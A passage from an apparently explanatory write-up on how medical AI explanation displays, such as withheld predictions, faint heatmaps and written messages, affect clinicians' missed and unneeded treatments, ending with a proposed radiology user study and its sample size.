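| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The remaining gap in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A null score would certainly make more mistakes than that.

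Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. If so, they misread it even though everyone in that group had to tick a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. Another possibility is that the visible predictions drew attention to the other diagnoses. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

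Experience with decision support tools might reduce the effect. The share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, with no significance test, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

A radiology report resembles the medical experiment more than the wildlife one, because it contains many statements and the program would show maps for only some of them. If "small effusion" has a bright map and "possible nodule" has none, the doctor might pay less attention to the nodule. But Jabbour and colleagues withheld the diagnosis itself, whereas a program that withholds a map would still display the sentence that names the finding. Seeing the sentence could make the doctor less likely to overlook the finding,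 or the sentence could seem to contradict the image.

### Which displays these studies support

The evidence best supports replacing a doubtful map with a written message. A faint map with a warning would resemble the condition in which Bondi and colleagues showed both the notice and the prediction. Healthcare Dive reported that, after the 2023 experiment, its researchers suggested text might explain a model better than images. This evidence is indirect because none of these experiments used a null token or compared a message with a faint map. Jabbour and colleagues' second experiment also had no group in which the program withheld predictions without a message, so it can't show whether the message was better or worse than silence.

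The message shown in place of a map should make clear that a missing map is not a negative result. "No location available. This does not mean that the finding is absent" would be safer than "Nothing to highlight", because the model may have failed to locate a real finding. For a sentence such as "PA views provided", a separate rule could omit both the map and the message.

Some developers instead tell users what a faint map means. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025), the researchers told radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if its heatmap was mostly blue or focused beyond the edges of the tumour. This addresses the ambiguity, but it works only if the colour scale lets a weak map stay blue and the user remembers the rule.

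If a program displays the null score, it should put it outside the X-ray, with its own label and scale. That would keep the patch from hiding the map or looking like a finding. The maps that remain could use an absolute colour scale with a legend. These recommendations follow from the arithmetic and the failure of the 2022 display, but no known user study has tested them for null tokens.

Such a study could randomly assign radiologists to see the same X-rays and sentences with a faint map, a rescaled map, a written message, or an unexplained blank space. It should include real lesions whose maps the program wrongly withholds, and measure missed findings, false alarms, and reading time. Asking participants what they thought the blank space meant would test the misreadings directly.

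The study would have to be much larger than the 2022 one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in missed findings from 31% to 42%, like the one in the experiment with deferral, researchers would need about 300 decisions about real findings for each display. They would need more if the same radiologists made many of those decisions, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.
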